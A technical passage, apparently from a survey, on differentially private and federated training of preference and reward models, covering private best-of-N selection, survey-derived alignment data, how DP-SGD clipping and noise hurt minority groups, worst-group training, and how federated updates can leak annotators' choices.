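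Each answer's probability of being chosen is then proportional to e^(ε × score / 2Δ). If Δ is 0.1 and ε is 1, an answer that scores 0.2 points higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

This noise can even improve the answers. Reward models make mistakes, and the more candidates a chatbot writes, the more likely the top score is to be one of those mistakes. Some randomness prevents the chatbot from exploiting these mistakes. Jain and colleagues calculate a threshold for ε above which privacy requires no more noise than good selection already does. In their worked example, it is about 0.8. The threshold depends on quantities that a developer can't observe, so the researchers propose a second method, PrivITP. It sets a noisy cut-off from one batch of answers, then goes through a fresh batch and returns an answer whose noisy score passes a random test above the cut-off.

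They tested both with Phi-3-Mini-Instruct, a small Microsoft model, on questions with known answers. The figures are the percentage change in accuracy when the model wrote 4,096 candidate answers instead of one.

| Test and reward model | Ordinary best-of-N | PrivBoN | PrivITP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths (GSM8K), Oasst | −5.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K), Llama | +7.6 | +6.9 | +7.5 |
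| Maths and chemistry (MMLU), Llama | −12.7 | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH), Armo | +6.1 | +4.5 | +7.0 |

The private methods avoided the worst failures and performed only slightly worse elsewhere. However, the questions were about maths and science, and a reward model for contested opinions has no correct answers to check against.

Two problems limit the method for preference data. The guarantee depends on a correct value of Δ, which Jain and colleagues take as given and which ordinary training of a neural network doesn't supply. Every answer also uses up more of the budget, so 100 answers at ε = 0.8 could add up to ε = 80. PrivITP uses less of the budget when it finds an acceptable answer early, which let it answer about three times as many questions in one experiment. But the total budget in that experiment was ε = 50, which gives no real protection. A public chatbot would exhaust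 any sensible budget within minutes, whereas a reward model trained with DP-SGD uses its budget only once, during training.

### The World Values Survey study

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, October 2026) is the study closest to group-labelled preference data. It uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 120 societies about subjects such as religion, politics and gender equality. Respondents rate statements on a scale instead of comparing two answers, so the trained model predicts a group's rating for each question.

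Qi and colleagues first attacked a model trained without privacy protection on the average answers of different regions. The attacker, who has the model's weights but not its training data, tries to reconstruct each region's typical answers and then work out which region a given record came from. The researchers plotted correct identifications against false alarms and concluded that the attacker has a high probability of success, but they didn't summarize that probability as a single number.

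This attack recovers the regional opinions that the developer wanted the model to learn, without identifying any respondent. A privacy guarantee for individual respondents would not prevent it. The attack is still harmful if, for example, a government wants to know which region holds a forbidden view.

For the main experiment, they took 94 survey questions and had a language model reword each one 20 times, which gave 1,500 training records and 380 test records. Every version of a question went into the same set. The label was normally the group's median answer. They compared three ways of adding noise:

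- *Randomised response* replaces the median with another answer at random, using the k-category method.
- *The exponential mechanism* looks at all the responses and picks an answer at random, strongly favouring those that more people gave. Its probabilities are proportional to e^(ε × number of people / 2).
- *DP-SGD* keeps the true median and adds noise during training.

The table shows each method's best result with Qwen3.5-9B, an open Chinese model. Error is the average distance between the predicted and true ratings, as a fraction of the scale.

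| Method | Lowest error | ε at which it occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No privacy | 0.0917 | – |
| Randomised response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 513 |

At ε = 16, randomised response is practically the same as training without privacy, although its result appears better. On a question with four options, the chance of a false label is about 1 in 3 million, so most likely all 1,500 labels were true. The difference between 0.0891 and 0.0917 must therefore come from chance in the training. Qi and colleagues ran each setting once, with a fixed random seed, and reported the best result from several rounds of training. They acknowledge that single runs may explain why some private versions of a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, beat the baseline. DP-SGD had an error 58% higher than training without privacy, even at an ε of 513, which provides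 no meaningful privacy. However, 1,500 records in batches of 32 are a very unfavourable test of DP-SGD.

The budgets also protect different things. For randomised response, ε covers one label, which is a whole group's median answer to one version of a question. One respondent among hundreds rarely changes a median, so each person was already fairly well hidden before the noise was added. The noise mostly hides the group's opinion, which the model is supposed to learn. The formal guarantee for a respondent is much weaker than the guarantee for one label, because the privacy loss adds up over every record that person contributed to.

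Rewording the questions creates another privacy weakness. Qi and colleagues count the expected number of false labels over all 1,500 records, which implies that each of a question's 20 versions gets fresh noise. With four options and ε = 1, a single label is true only 48% of the time, but the most common label among the 20 is true about nine times in ten. As with an annotator's attributes, randomising each median once and reusing the result fixes this.

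The exponential mechanism's ε covers one respondent's answer to one question, which is a more useful guarantee. The mechanism also needs little noise in a large group. If 20 more people gave one answer than another, the mechanism is about 22,000 times as likely to select the more common one at ε = 1. Its higher error seems to come from choosing the most common answer instead of the median, since training on the most common answer did badly even without privacy. A version that favours answers near the median would probably do better, and it should be tested before anyone concludes that randomised response is the best choice for survey data.

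A second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, which records the distribution of answers to multiple-choice questions in each country. The model had to reproduce these distributions, and the score measures how closely it did so, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Similarity to human answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.686 |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 0.748 |
| Randomised response, ε = 5 | 0.836 |
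| Randomised response, ε = 10 | 0.846 |
| Randomised response, ε = 20 | 0.843 |
| No privacy | 0.843 |

At ε = 1, the model gained about 40% of what it would have gained without privacy, the study's most encouraging result at a meaningful privacy budget. Both label methods did much better than DP-SGD, Qi and colleagues report. Strong noise also made the models' answers more evenly spread than people's actual answers, as expected when training on randomised labels with the ordinary loss. Qi and colleagues didn't try a corrected loss, which should remove that distortion on average.

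### Choosing a method

| What must stay hidden | Whom annotators trust | Records per person | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The label | Nobody | One or a few | Randomised response with the corrected loss |
| The label | The developer | One or a few | Noise in the training loss |
| Prompt, answers and label | The developer | One or a few | DP-SGD on a small reward model |
| Everything a person contributed | The developer | Many | DP-SGD with one clipped gradient per person |
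| Training data, from chatbot users only | The developer | Any, if Δ is known | Private best-of-N, for a limited number of answers |

Label privacy doesn't protect an annotator's group. If a developer trains a separate reward model for each religious group, an annotator's religion determines which model their comparisons affect, even if the preference labels are randomised. DP-SGD can hide the annotator's religion if the guarantee covers adding or removing all of a person's records. Changing someone's religion would then remove their records from one model and add them to another, so the total privacy loss would be at most 2ε. However, DP-SGD adds more noise relative to the signal in the smaller group's model, and it can reduce accuracy more for minorities than for the majority even when everyone shares a model.

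The table has no good option for annotators who trust nobody and make many comparisons. The best remedy is to use fewer comparisons from each annotator. Suppose each annotator in Community Alignment has a total privacy budget of ε = 2. Spreading it over 67 labels each would make the dataset's 233,319 comparisons about as informative as 50 true labels. Using the whole budget on one randomly chosen comparison from each of the 3,603 annotators would make those 3,603 comparisons about as informative as 2,100 true labels.

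## Keeping private training accurate for minority groups

DP-SGD can make a reward model much less accurate for a minority group while hardly changing its average accuracy. Clipping shrinks the largest gradients, which come from the comparisons the model predicts worst, often those made by minority annotators. The added noise then obscures much of the remaining signal from those comparisons.

### What clipping does to dissent

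Suppose 10% of annotators prefer answer A and 90% prefer B. The reward model has one adjustable score, the difference between A and B, which implies some probability p of choosing A. An annotator who chose A pushes the score up with a gradient of 1 − p. One who chose B pushes it down with a gradient of p, so no gradient is larger than 1. Training settles where the pushes balance:

0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.9 × p, which gives p = 10%.

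Now suppose the developer clips gradients at 0.3. People who chose B have gradients of 0.1 or less near the balance point, so clipping doesn't affect them. Each dissenter's gradient would be about 0.9, and clipping cuts it to 0.3. The balance becomes

0.1 × 0.3 = 0.9 × p, which gives p = 3.3%.

The model now understates the dissent by a factor of three, and the score difference has widened from −2.2 to −3.4. Recruiting more annotators wouldn't help, because the error comes from the clipping rule, not chance. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since the model favours B in both cases and predicts 90% of choices correctly.

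If a minority share s dissents and the clipping limit C is below 1 − s, training settles at p = C × s / (1 − s). Clipping at 0.3 would turn the invented study's pooled 41.5% into 21%. Training a separate model for each group wouldn't prevent this. The small group's model would settle at 87% for A instead of 70%, and the model for everyone else at 20% instead of 40%. Clipping exaggerates the most common view in whatever group a model trains on, so it would also harm the 300 members of the small group who chose B.

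A limit of 0.9 would remove the distortion in the first example, but it would also triple the noise, because DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to the limit.

### What noise does to a weak signal

A model that treats groups differently has to learn some of its weights from one group's comparisons alone. Suppose one weight applies only to the small group, the clipping limit is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A random batch of 500 comparisons contains about 25 from the group. If the model predicts that the group prefers a response 65% of the time when the true rate is 70%, the gradients from those comparisons add up to 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 on average, only slightly more than the noise. The same error on the other 475 comparisons gives a total of about 24. Training for more steps helps average out the noise but uses more of the privacy budget.

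Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, proved a similar result for simple image classifiers. Their upper bound on the error from privacy noise is inversely proportional to both a group's share of the data and the strength of the features that distinguish the group's data, so halving either one doubles the bound. A group whose preferences show only faintly in the text would therefore lose more accuracy than a group of the same size whose preferences show clearly.

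Their analysis is also a reason to be cautious about small private reward models on top of a frozen language model, because public pretraining helps less when the private data have different features. If a community's concerns rarely appear in the pretraining text, the frozen model may not represent them well enough for a private final layer to learn them.

### Evidence from images and text

The best-known experiment on this problem is in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. A batch of 256 images then contained only two or three 8s. The table compares accuracy on 8s with accuracy on 2s, which remained common.

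| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No privacy | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.2 | 77% | 98% |

Average accuracy over all ten digits would fall by only about three points. Clipping alone and noise alone each left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them. Without clipping, the 8s had gradients large enough to overcome the noise. Clipping cut those gradients to about the size of the noise, and the model never finished learning the digit.

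Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a classifier on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training reduced accuracy far more on the African-American English tweets. However, they had added a telltale emoji to 90% of the tweets to speed up training, so the size of that drop is a poor guide to what would happen with ordinary text.

A developer can't assume from a group's size alone that private training will reduce its accuracy the most. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) confirmed a larger loss for an underrepresented class of images but found no consistent pattern in two census datasets, Adult and Dutch. In one comparison, DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for men, although women had lower accuracy without private training.

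### Clipping limits that adapt

Some versions of DP-SGD adjust the clipping limit during training to follow the typical size of the gradients. This reduces noise as the model improves, but it can remove a minority's influence on the result. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a dataset in which 60% of values are 0 and 40% are 1, so the true mean is 0.4. As the estimate approaches 0, the majority's gradients shrink, so the limit shrinks too, which weakens the minority's gradients and moves the estimate even closer to the majority's value. The formula above gives the same result, because p goes to zero when C does.

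Their remedy is to set a minimum for the limit on gradient size. At each step, the algorithm makes a noisy count of the gradients well above the current limit, then raises or lowers the limit accordingly. The privacy accountant includes the privacy loss from this count.

They tested this on MNIST with about 600 images of the digit 8, and on Fashion MNIST, which has ten equally common types of clothing, some easy to confuse. The figures show a small neural network's accuracy on the class it predicted least accurately, averaged over ten runs.

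| Dataset | ε | Fixed limit | Adaptive, no floor | Adaptive with floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, few 8s | 1 | 63% | 65% | 70% |
| | 2 | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| | 4 | 72% | 64% | 79% |
| Fashion MNIST | 1 | 39% | 41% | 49% |
| | 2 | 48% | 36% | 59% |
| | 4 | 42% | 40% | 55% |

The floor helped in every row. Weaker privacy did not always help the worst-performing class. Without a floor, accuracy on the rare digit fell from 71% to 64% as privacy weakened from ε = 2 to ε = 4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training can concentrate more on the majority when there is less noise.

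The evidence for demographic groups is weaker. On Adult and Dutch, where Zhao and colleagues compared accuracy for women and men, the floor's advantage over a fixed limit was not statistically significant. The table also leaves out the privacy loss from trying many settings. When the researchers counted the full search, the total ε was 4.1 for MNIST and 13.4 for Fashion MNIST. With a much shorter search and a total ε of 1.7, adaptive clipping with a floor did no better on the rare digit than adaptive clipping without one. A floor of 0.1 worked nearly as well as a tuned one in most tests, so it is a sensible default for a developer who can't run a search.

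### Training for the worst-off group

Better clipping reduces only the harm that private training adds. It doesn't solve the pooling problem, which exists even without noise. When two groups disagree about the same answers, a single score can't match both groups' preferences. Digit recognition doesn't have this problem because people agree on which digit an image shows, so one model can learn them all.

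Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the highest group loss. It gives each group a weight, trains on the weighted losses, and repeatedly raises the weight of the group with the highest loss. In the invented study, a single shared score would settle at 50%, where both groups have the same loss. The small group would then have a third of the total weight, so each member's comparison would count 9.5 times as much as one from the large group.

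When one group prefers answer A and another prefers B, a model that rates them equally reflects neither group's preference. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) therefore includes the group in the model's input, so that answers can differ by group, and applies worst-group training to direct preference optimisation. It reports significantly better results for the worst-off groups. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on everyone's comparisons, from which it mostly learns the majority's preferences, and then fine-tunes a copy on each minority group's comparisons.

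Worst-group training conflicts with DP-SGD because it increases some people's influence, which clipping limits. At the start of training, when the model predicts 50%, every gradient in the invented study has a size of 0.5. The group weights would raise a member's gradient to 3.3 and lower anyone else's to 0.35. Clipping at 1 would then reduce each member's influence from 9.5 times anyone else's to about three times.

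*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) avoids this by drawing more examples from the worst-off group instead of enlarging their gradients. A batch of 500 would contain about 167 comparisons from the small group and 333 from everyone else. Members of the small group would then appear in batches more often and lose more privacy, so the method, ASC, adjusts each group's clipping limit to keep the privacy loss equal across groups. The table shows accuracy at ε = 1 for the worst group, with the average over groups in brackets.

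| Method | MNIST, few 8s | Celebrity photos | Bank fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DP-SGD | 20% (85%) | 17% (68%) | 1% (50%) |
| DP-SGD with group weights | 63% (75%) | 28% (73%) | 45% (56%) |
| ASC | 75% (86%) | 64% (76%) | 46% (58%) |

These are large improvements at a meaningful privacy budget. However, a very small group's total influence is still capped in proportion to its size. The privacy guarantee also covers a record's contents but not its group, so whoever runs the training must know each annotator's true group and protect it in some other way.

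Boosting a group's influence on training may also expose its members to more privacy risk. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) found that groups contributing more to the gradients during DP-SGD had a higher measured risk of leaks. The formal limit on privacy loss is the same for everyone, but the actual loss for people in a boosted group may come closer to it.

A small gap between groups does not prove that the training worked. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022) combined DP-SGD with worst-group training on five datasets. Privacy generally widened the gap between the best and worst groups in ordinary training, but narrowed it in four of the five datasets under worst-group training. On celebrity photos at ε of about 1, the gap fell from 51 points to 6, while overall accuracy fell from 95% to 87%. On American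 company reviews, the overall score fell from 0.90 to 0.34, which is too low for the model to be useful to any group, including minorities.

### When the group labels are random

All these methods require data on which group each annotator belongs to. If annotators' devices randomise membership at ε = 1, most people recorded as members of the small group are in the majority, so worst-group training would give the extra weight mostly to majority members.

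| Training in the invented study | Predicted share for A | Score difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone pooled | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| Worst group, true membership | 50% | 0 |
| Worst group, reported membership | 43.8% | −0.25 |

Even after all the weight has moved to the people who reported membership, the model still favours B.

Random errors in group labels can be less harmful than this. *BARACK* (2022) ran worst-group training after randomly flipping group labels at the same error rates as a model that guessed people's groups. In most settings, the worst group's accuracy fell only a little. The important number is the proportion of people labelled as members of a group who really belong to it. At ε = 1, this is one in eight for a 5% minority and nearly three in four for two groups of equal size.

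### Correcting for noisy groups

The weights that recover a group's average preference can also recover its loss if the developer applies them to the loss on each comparison instead of to the preference label. On average, the result closely matches the small group's true loss. The shared score would then settle at 50% in nearly every repetition of the invented study, because any estimate above 50% for the small group leads to the same compromise. A separate model for the group would still have a standard error of about 8 points. As with randomised preference labels, the developer has to limit the model's scores.

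Mozannar and colleagues use this kind of correction to train classifiers that treat groups equally. Their method has two stages, each using half the data:

1. Train a classifier that ignores the reported attribute but has similar error rates across the *reported* groups.
2. Estimate the classifier's error rates in the *true* groups, then change some of its decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the reported group, until the estimated rates match.

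They proved that the remaining difference between the true groups shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people, however complex the classifier is. The method also lowers accuracy, more so as ε gets smaller. They tested it by predicting income for the 48,842 people in Adult, with randomised gender. The second stage reduced discrimination at every privacy level tested, but it also reduced accuracy. Gender divides people into two large groups, so little can be learned from this test about a 5% minority. The second stage would also be awkward for a chatbot, because every user would have to send a randomised report of their group.

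Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, assume less about the noise. They proved that if a classifier meets a fairness target on the reported groups, it misses the target on the true groups by at most γ. Here γ measures how different the true group's data are from the reported group's, on a scale from 0 to 1. They propose two ways to close this gap:

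- *Guard against every possible group.* Training must meet the target for every distribution of data within γ of the reported group's.
- *Use probabilities of membership.* Training must meet the target for every way of assigning people to groups that fits the known error rates.

Any solution that fully meets either set of conditions is fair to the true groups. The second approach has an algorithm that provably finds a near-optimal solution, but it may be too slow to run. The faster version that was tested has no such proof.

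They tested both methods on the Adult dataset, grouped by three racial categories, and on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, grouped by three levels of education. They moved between 10% and 50% of people to another group at random, which is equivalent to randomised response with ε between 2.9 and 0.7. As the noise increased, models trained on the reported groups missed the fairness target for the true groups by more. Both methods met the target on average at every noise level but made more errors, especially the one based on γ.

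Neither method suits randomised response in a small group. Wang and colleagues suggest setting γ to the proportion of members with a false label, which would be 27% at ε = 1. This works only if noise leaves the group's size unchanged, but randomised response would make the group appear to grow from 5% to 29%. Seven in eight of the people reporting membership wouldn't belong to the group, so the safe value of γ is 87.5%, which would make training extremely cautious. The approach based on probabilities does no better, because the known error rates are compatible with all 1,000 members having chosen A, or none of them.

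The correction by Mozannar and colleagues is the better option when software adds the noise, because it uses the fact that the software changes people's recorded groups independently of their choices. The methods of Wang and colleagues make more sense when people misreport their group for unknown reasons or when a developer guesses it from other data.

No published study seems to have tested private worst-group training, or either correction for noisy groups, on group-labelled preference data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization* and *PAFO* use such data without privacy noise, and the private methods come from work on images, income and credit. The calculations for the invented study suggest that the same problems would arise with preference data, but they involve only one question and one score. Nobody knows how well the corrections would work for a real reward model, which has to generalise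 across thousands of prompts.

### What to measure

A developer should measure the harm directly by training one version of the reward model without privacy and others at several budgets, such as ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the version without privacy predicts a group's choices badly, the likely cause is pooling or too little data from the group. If only the private versions do badly, the developer should first try a higher clipping limit or larger batches. Testing a single budget isn't enough, because the worst group's accuracy can fall even as ε rises.

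The developer should mainly track accuracy for each group, measured on annotators whose comparisons it kept out of training. Each group's accuracy also needs its own benchmark, since even a perfect model of the small group would predict only 70% of its choices on the invented question. The developer should also compare the share the model predicts for each answer with the share of annotators who chose it. This would reveal the clipping error that turned 10% into 3.3% without changing accuracy.

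The test data need protection as well. Suppose the developer sets aside 4,000 annotators, including 200 from the small group. If their devices randomised group membership at ε = 1, the model's measured accuracy for the small group would have a standard error of about 18 points, too large to choose between models. With a trusted holder or separate custody, sampling error would contribute 3.2 points and privacy noise at ε = 1 only 1.7. But testing five models within the same total privacy budget would raise the noise to 8.6 points for each, so the developer should use this budget on two or three finalists and make earlier decisions with other data.

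## Federated preference learning

Most of the private training methods described so far need one organisation to hold everyone's comparisons. In federated learning, the comparisons stay with their separate holders, called clients. A client can be one person's phone or an organisation that holds the data of a whole demographic group. Whether a minority's preferences count depends largely on how the server combines the clients' updates or scores.

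### One round of training

When each person is a client, a round of the standard method, federated averaging, works like this:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model for a few steps on its own comparisons.
3. Each client returns the changed weights and keeps the comparisons.
4. The server averages the returned weights, usually giving more influence to clients with more data, and begins the next round with the result.

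The server can do this without knowing anybody's religion or age, but then it can't tell whether the model works for a religious minority.

When each group is a client, the steps are the same, but one client trains on the data of all the group's members. This makes it easy to compare groups, but someone must already know who belongs to which group. If a polling company does the sorting, it holds all the sensitive records that federated learning was meant to keep apart. Community organisations could each hold only their own members' data, but people belong to several groups at once, so a conservative Protestant's answers might go to two organisations.

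The server's averaging weights can change which answer the model favours. Suppose the small group in the invented study is one client, everyone else is another, and they train a single shared score with one step per round. If the server weights clients by their number of comparisons, the score converges to 41.5% for A, the pooled rate. If it weights them equally, the score converges to 55%, so the model favours A even though most annotators chose B.

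### Selectors trained on people's devices

Training a reward model is demanding for a phone because each step must process two answers and keep both calculations in memory. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) replace the reward model with a binary selector, a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and outputs the letter of the better one. Their basic method, FedBis, trains one selector by federated averaging. The developer then uses a chatbot to generate pairs of answers to the developer's own prompts, labels the pairs with the selector, and trains the chatbot on those labels with direct preference optimisation.

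A second method, FedBiscuit, trains several selectors for people with differing tastes. Every client periodically reports how badly each selector predicts that client's choices. The server then assigns clients to the selectors that suit them best, while keeping the resulting clusters equal in size. When the selectors disagree about a pair of answers, the majority decides the label.

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on summarization and question answering. For summarization, the clients were 53 real annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and an AI judge compared the trained chatbots' summaries with human ones. For question answering, they divided Reddit answers among 200 simulated clients, mostly by topic, and treated the answer with more likes as preferred. GPT-4 compared the chatbots' answers with its own. The table gives win rates when the selector was Gemma-2B.

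| Task and chatbot | Before training | FedBis | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Gemma-2B | 67.3% | 77.3% | 83.8% |
| Summaries, LLaMA-2-7B | 76.8% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| Questions, Gemma-2B | 2.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Questions, LLaMA-2-7B | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.6% |

FedBis and FedBiscuit both improved the chatbots, but it is unclear whether several selectors are better than one. With a smaller selector, Qwen-2, FedBis beat FedBiscuit on Gemma-2B's summaries, 86.7% to 78.5%. The summary annotators met occasionally to agree on standards, so there were few differences in taste for FedBiscuit to learn.

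FedBiscuit's design is unlikely to represent small minorities well. If the hypothetical study used three equal clusters, each would have about 6,667 people, so the small group could make up at most 15% of any cluster. Even if one selector learned to choose A, the other two could outvote it.

In *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each client trains the whole model on its own feedback, not just a selector. The reward for each output is a standard reward plus λ times the user's feedback, so a larger λ means more personalisation. In one test, ten users of the film-rating site MovieLens jointly trained a model to predict which films each would rate highly. Average accuracy rose from 63% to 78% over five rounds. But the correlation between the model's ranking of films and the user's own ranged from 0.06 to 0.61, so the model served some users badly despite the higher average accuracy.

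A second test trained GPT-2 to write film reviews, with 50,000 real reviews split among five clients. In a single run, the federated version caught up with central training after about 1,500 samples. A program simulated the human feedback in both tests.

### Groups that train a predictor together

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each group as a client. The groups jointly train a small model that uses a group's answers to a few survey questions to predict how that group would answer a new one. The data came from the Pew Research Center's global surveys of public opinion. Three-fifths of the groups took part in training, and the rest were held out to test whether the model works for groups it wasn't trained on.

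Keeping the groups' data apart did not reduce accuracy. On the unseen groups, federated training scored about 4% higher than central training and was about equally fair. Srewa and colleagues report that it converged 46% faster, in 634 rounds instead of 1,180 passes through the groups. However, each round included six passes through a group's data, so federated training required more computing overall. The server weights each group by the size of its dataset, so groups with few survey answers still have little influence on the predictor.

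### A shared start for personal models

A developer can also train one shared reward model and let each person's device adapt it. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40 simulated clients in four groups. Each group wanted answers that were either elementary or PhD-level, and either humorous or serious. The table shows how often the reward model predicted a client's choices before and after ten training steps on that client's own data.

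| Clients per group | Starting model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | Separate central model for each group | 92% | 91% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | One federated model | 50% | 93% |
| 15, 15, 5, 5 | One federated model | 62% | 62% |
| 15, 15, 5, 5 | One federated model, groups sampled equally | 55% | 92% |

When the groups were equal in size, the shared model predicted preferences no better than chance but adapted almost immediately. Kim and colleagues explain that clients agree on what makes an answer humorous and disagree only about whether humour is good. Averaging strengthens the shared knowledge, while the opposing preferences cancel out. When the groups are unequal, the preferences don't cancel out, and the model learns the majority's preference so strongly that ten adaptation steps can't reverse it.

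The FedGD method corrects the imbalance between groups without asking clients which group they belong to. The server trains several models, and each client joins the one that predicts its choices best, which sorts the clients into groups. The server then starts a new shared model and samples clients so that each group appears equally often.

FedGD's advantage over ordinary federated averaging was smaller in longer and more realistic tests. After 400 rounds instead of 200, FedGD reached 92% with unequal groups and ordinary averaging reached 91%. On data from 34 real annotators, FedGD reached 64.4% and ordinary averaging 63.0%, a difference too small to be sure of from one run.

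In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the reward model an extra input, a list of 32 numbers that describes the client's taste. If a client has little data, its list can easily end up uninformative. To prevent this, each client sends the average and spread of its numbers to the server, which passes them to other clients. Those clients learn to use the information from clients with similar tastes.

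In the main test, half the clients had only comparisons about helpfulness, and half had only comparisons about harmlessness. With 100 clients and Gemma-2B, the method had a win rate of 60% on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness, compared with 43% and 76% for FedBiscuit. It did nearly as well for new clients as for those it had trained on. However, each evaluation used at most 30 answers, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

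### Whose scores count

Groups can also help train a chatbot without training anything themselves. The server's chatbot answers some questions, each group scores the answers, and the server combines the scores into one reward. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, compared several rules for combining them:

- *Average* gives every group an equal say, whatever its size, but a high score from one group can make up for a low score from another.
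- *Minimum* counts only the least satisfied group and ignores the rest.
- *Maximum* counts only the most satisfied group, which is the worst rule for a neglected minority.
- *Adaptive weighting* gives more influence to groups that have scored the chatbot poorly in the past.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, developed the adaptive rule further. The server keeps a history score h for each group, made up of 80% of the old value and 20% of the group's latest average score. A group's weight is

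α = exp((1 − h) / 0.1) / (the sum of the same expression over all groups).

Suppose three groups have history scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60.

| | h | exp((1 − h) / 0.1) | Weight α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 0.80 | 7.4 | 10% |
| Group 2 | 0.75 | 12.2 | 16% |
| Group 3 | 0.60 | 54.6 | 74% |

The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the average of exp(α × score) over the groups. The table applies each rule to three possible answers, with the highest reward under each rule in bold.

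| Answer | Scores from groups 1, 2 and 3 | Average | Minimum | APPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | **0.75** | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Y | 0.85, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.55 | **0.22** |
| Z | 0.60, 0.60, 0.57 | 0.59 | **0.57** | 0.21 |

Averaging favours X, which group 3 dislikes. The minimum rule favours Z, which scores only 0.02 higher than Y for group 3 but much lower for the other groups. APPA favours Y. If group 3's next average score is 0.80, its history rises to 0.64 and its weight falls from 74% to 65%, so its extra influence shrinks as the chatbot improves for that group.

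APPA switches to a plain average when the groups' scores are nearly equal. It measures how equal they are with a fairness index, the average of 1 / (1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. The index for these three answers is about 0.96, below APPA's cut-off of 0.99, so the adaptive weights apply. The 2025 version used a cut-off of 0.9 and would have averaged the scores here, despite group 3's dissatisfaction with X.

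Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on opinion surveys, with either countries or American demographic groups as clients. The chatbot had to either predict the percentage of people who chose each option or rank the options by popularity. The table shows the worst-off group's score in some of these tests.

| Task and model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries, ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
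| Countries, ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, percentages, Gemma-2-2B | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| American groups, ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| American groups, ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |

The paper's headline result, a gain of up to 28% over averaging for the worst-off group, comes from the first row. Most other gains were between 2% and 22%. The 28% gain is also in large part because averaging did so badly. Before any of this training, the Gemma model scored 0.434 for its worst-off group, and APPA improved on that by only 6%.

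A bigger problem is that Srewa and colleagues used PluralLLM's predictions of group opinion as the correct answers in both training and testing, because many groups had not answered every question. If PluralLLM predicted that 60% of a group preferred an option when the true figure was 70%, a chatbot that answered 60% would get a perfect score. The results therefore show that APPA can balance the predicted opinions of different groups, but not how closely the chatbot matches what their members think.

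Treating groups equally also gives small samples more influence. A group of 8 people starts with the same weight as a group of 8,000, and if the smaller group scores low by chance, APPA will raise its weight further.

### What an update gives away

Wu and colleagues say their method collects preferences "without jeopardizing user privacy". Keeping the raw data on people's devices prevents some harm, since someone who breaks into the server won't find everyone's choices there. But it provides no formal privacy guarantee, and a model update sent from a device can reveal exactly what an annotator chose.

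Suppose the server supplies two answers, and a client trains only the last layer of a reward model on the annotator's choice between them. If f(A) and f(B) are the features of the two answers, a training step moves the weights in the direction f(A) − f(B) if the annotator chose A, and in the opposite direction if the annotator chose B. The server knows the features of both answers, so it can infer the choice from the update. In the invented study, this would reveal all 20,000 preference labels.

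An annotator with 67 comparisons would hardly be safer. The update would be a sum of 67 such differences, and because the layer has 2,000 weights, a server that knows which pairs the annotator judged can usually solve for every choice.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) calls a server like this "honest-but-curious" because it follows the training procedure but studies the updates it receives. If annotators write their own prompts, the server has to reconstruct the data first. It can start with random noise, calculate the update the noise would produce, and adjust the noise until that update matches the real one. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) found that a server can make this easier just by choosing which model everyone trains. Adding trainable position information to an image model helped the server recover clients' pictures, even though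 the clients trained the same way as before.

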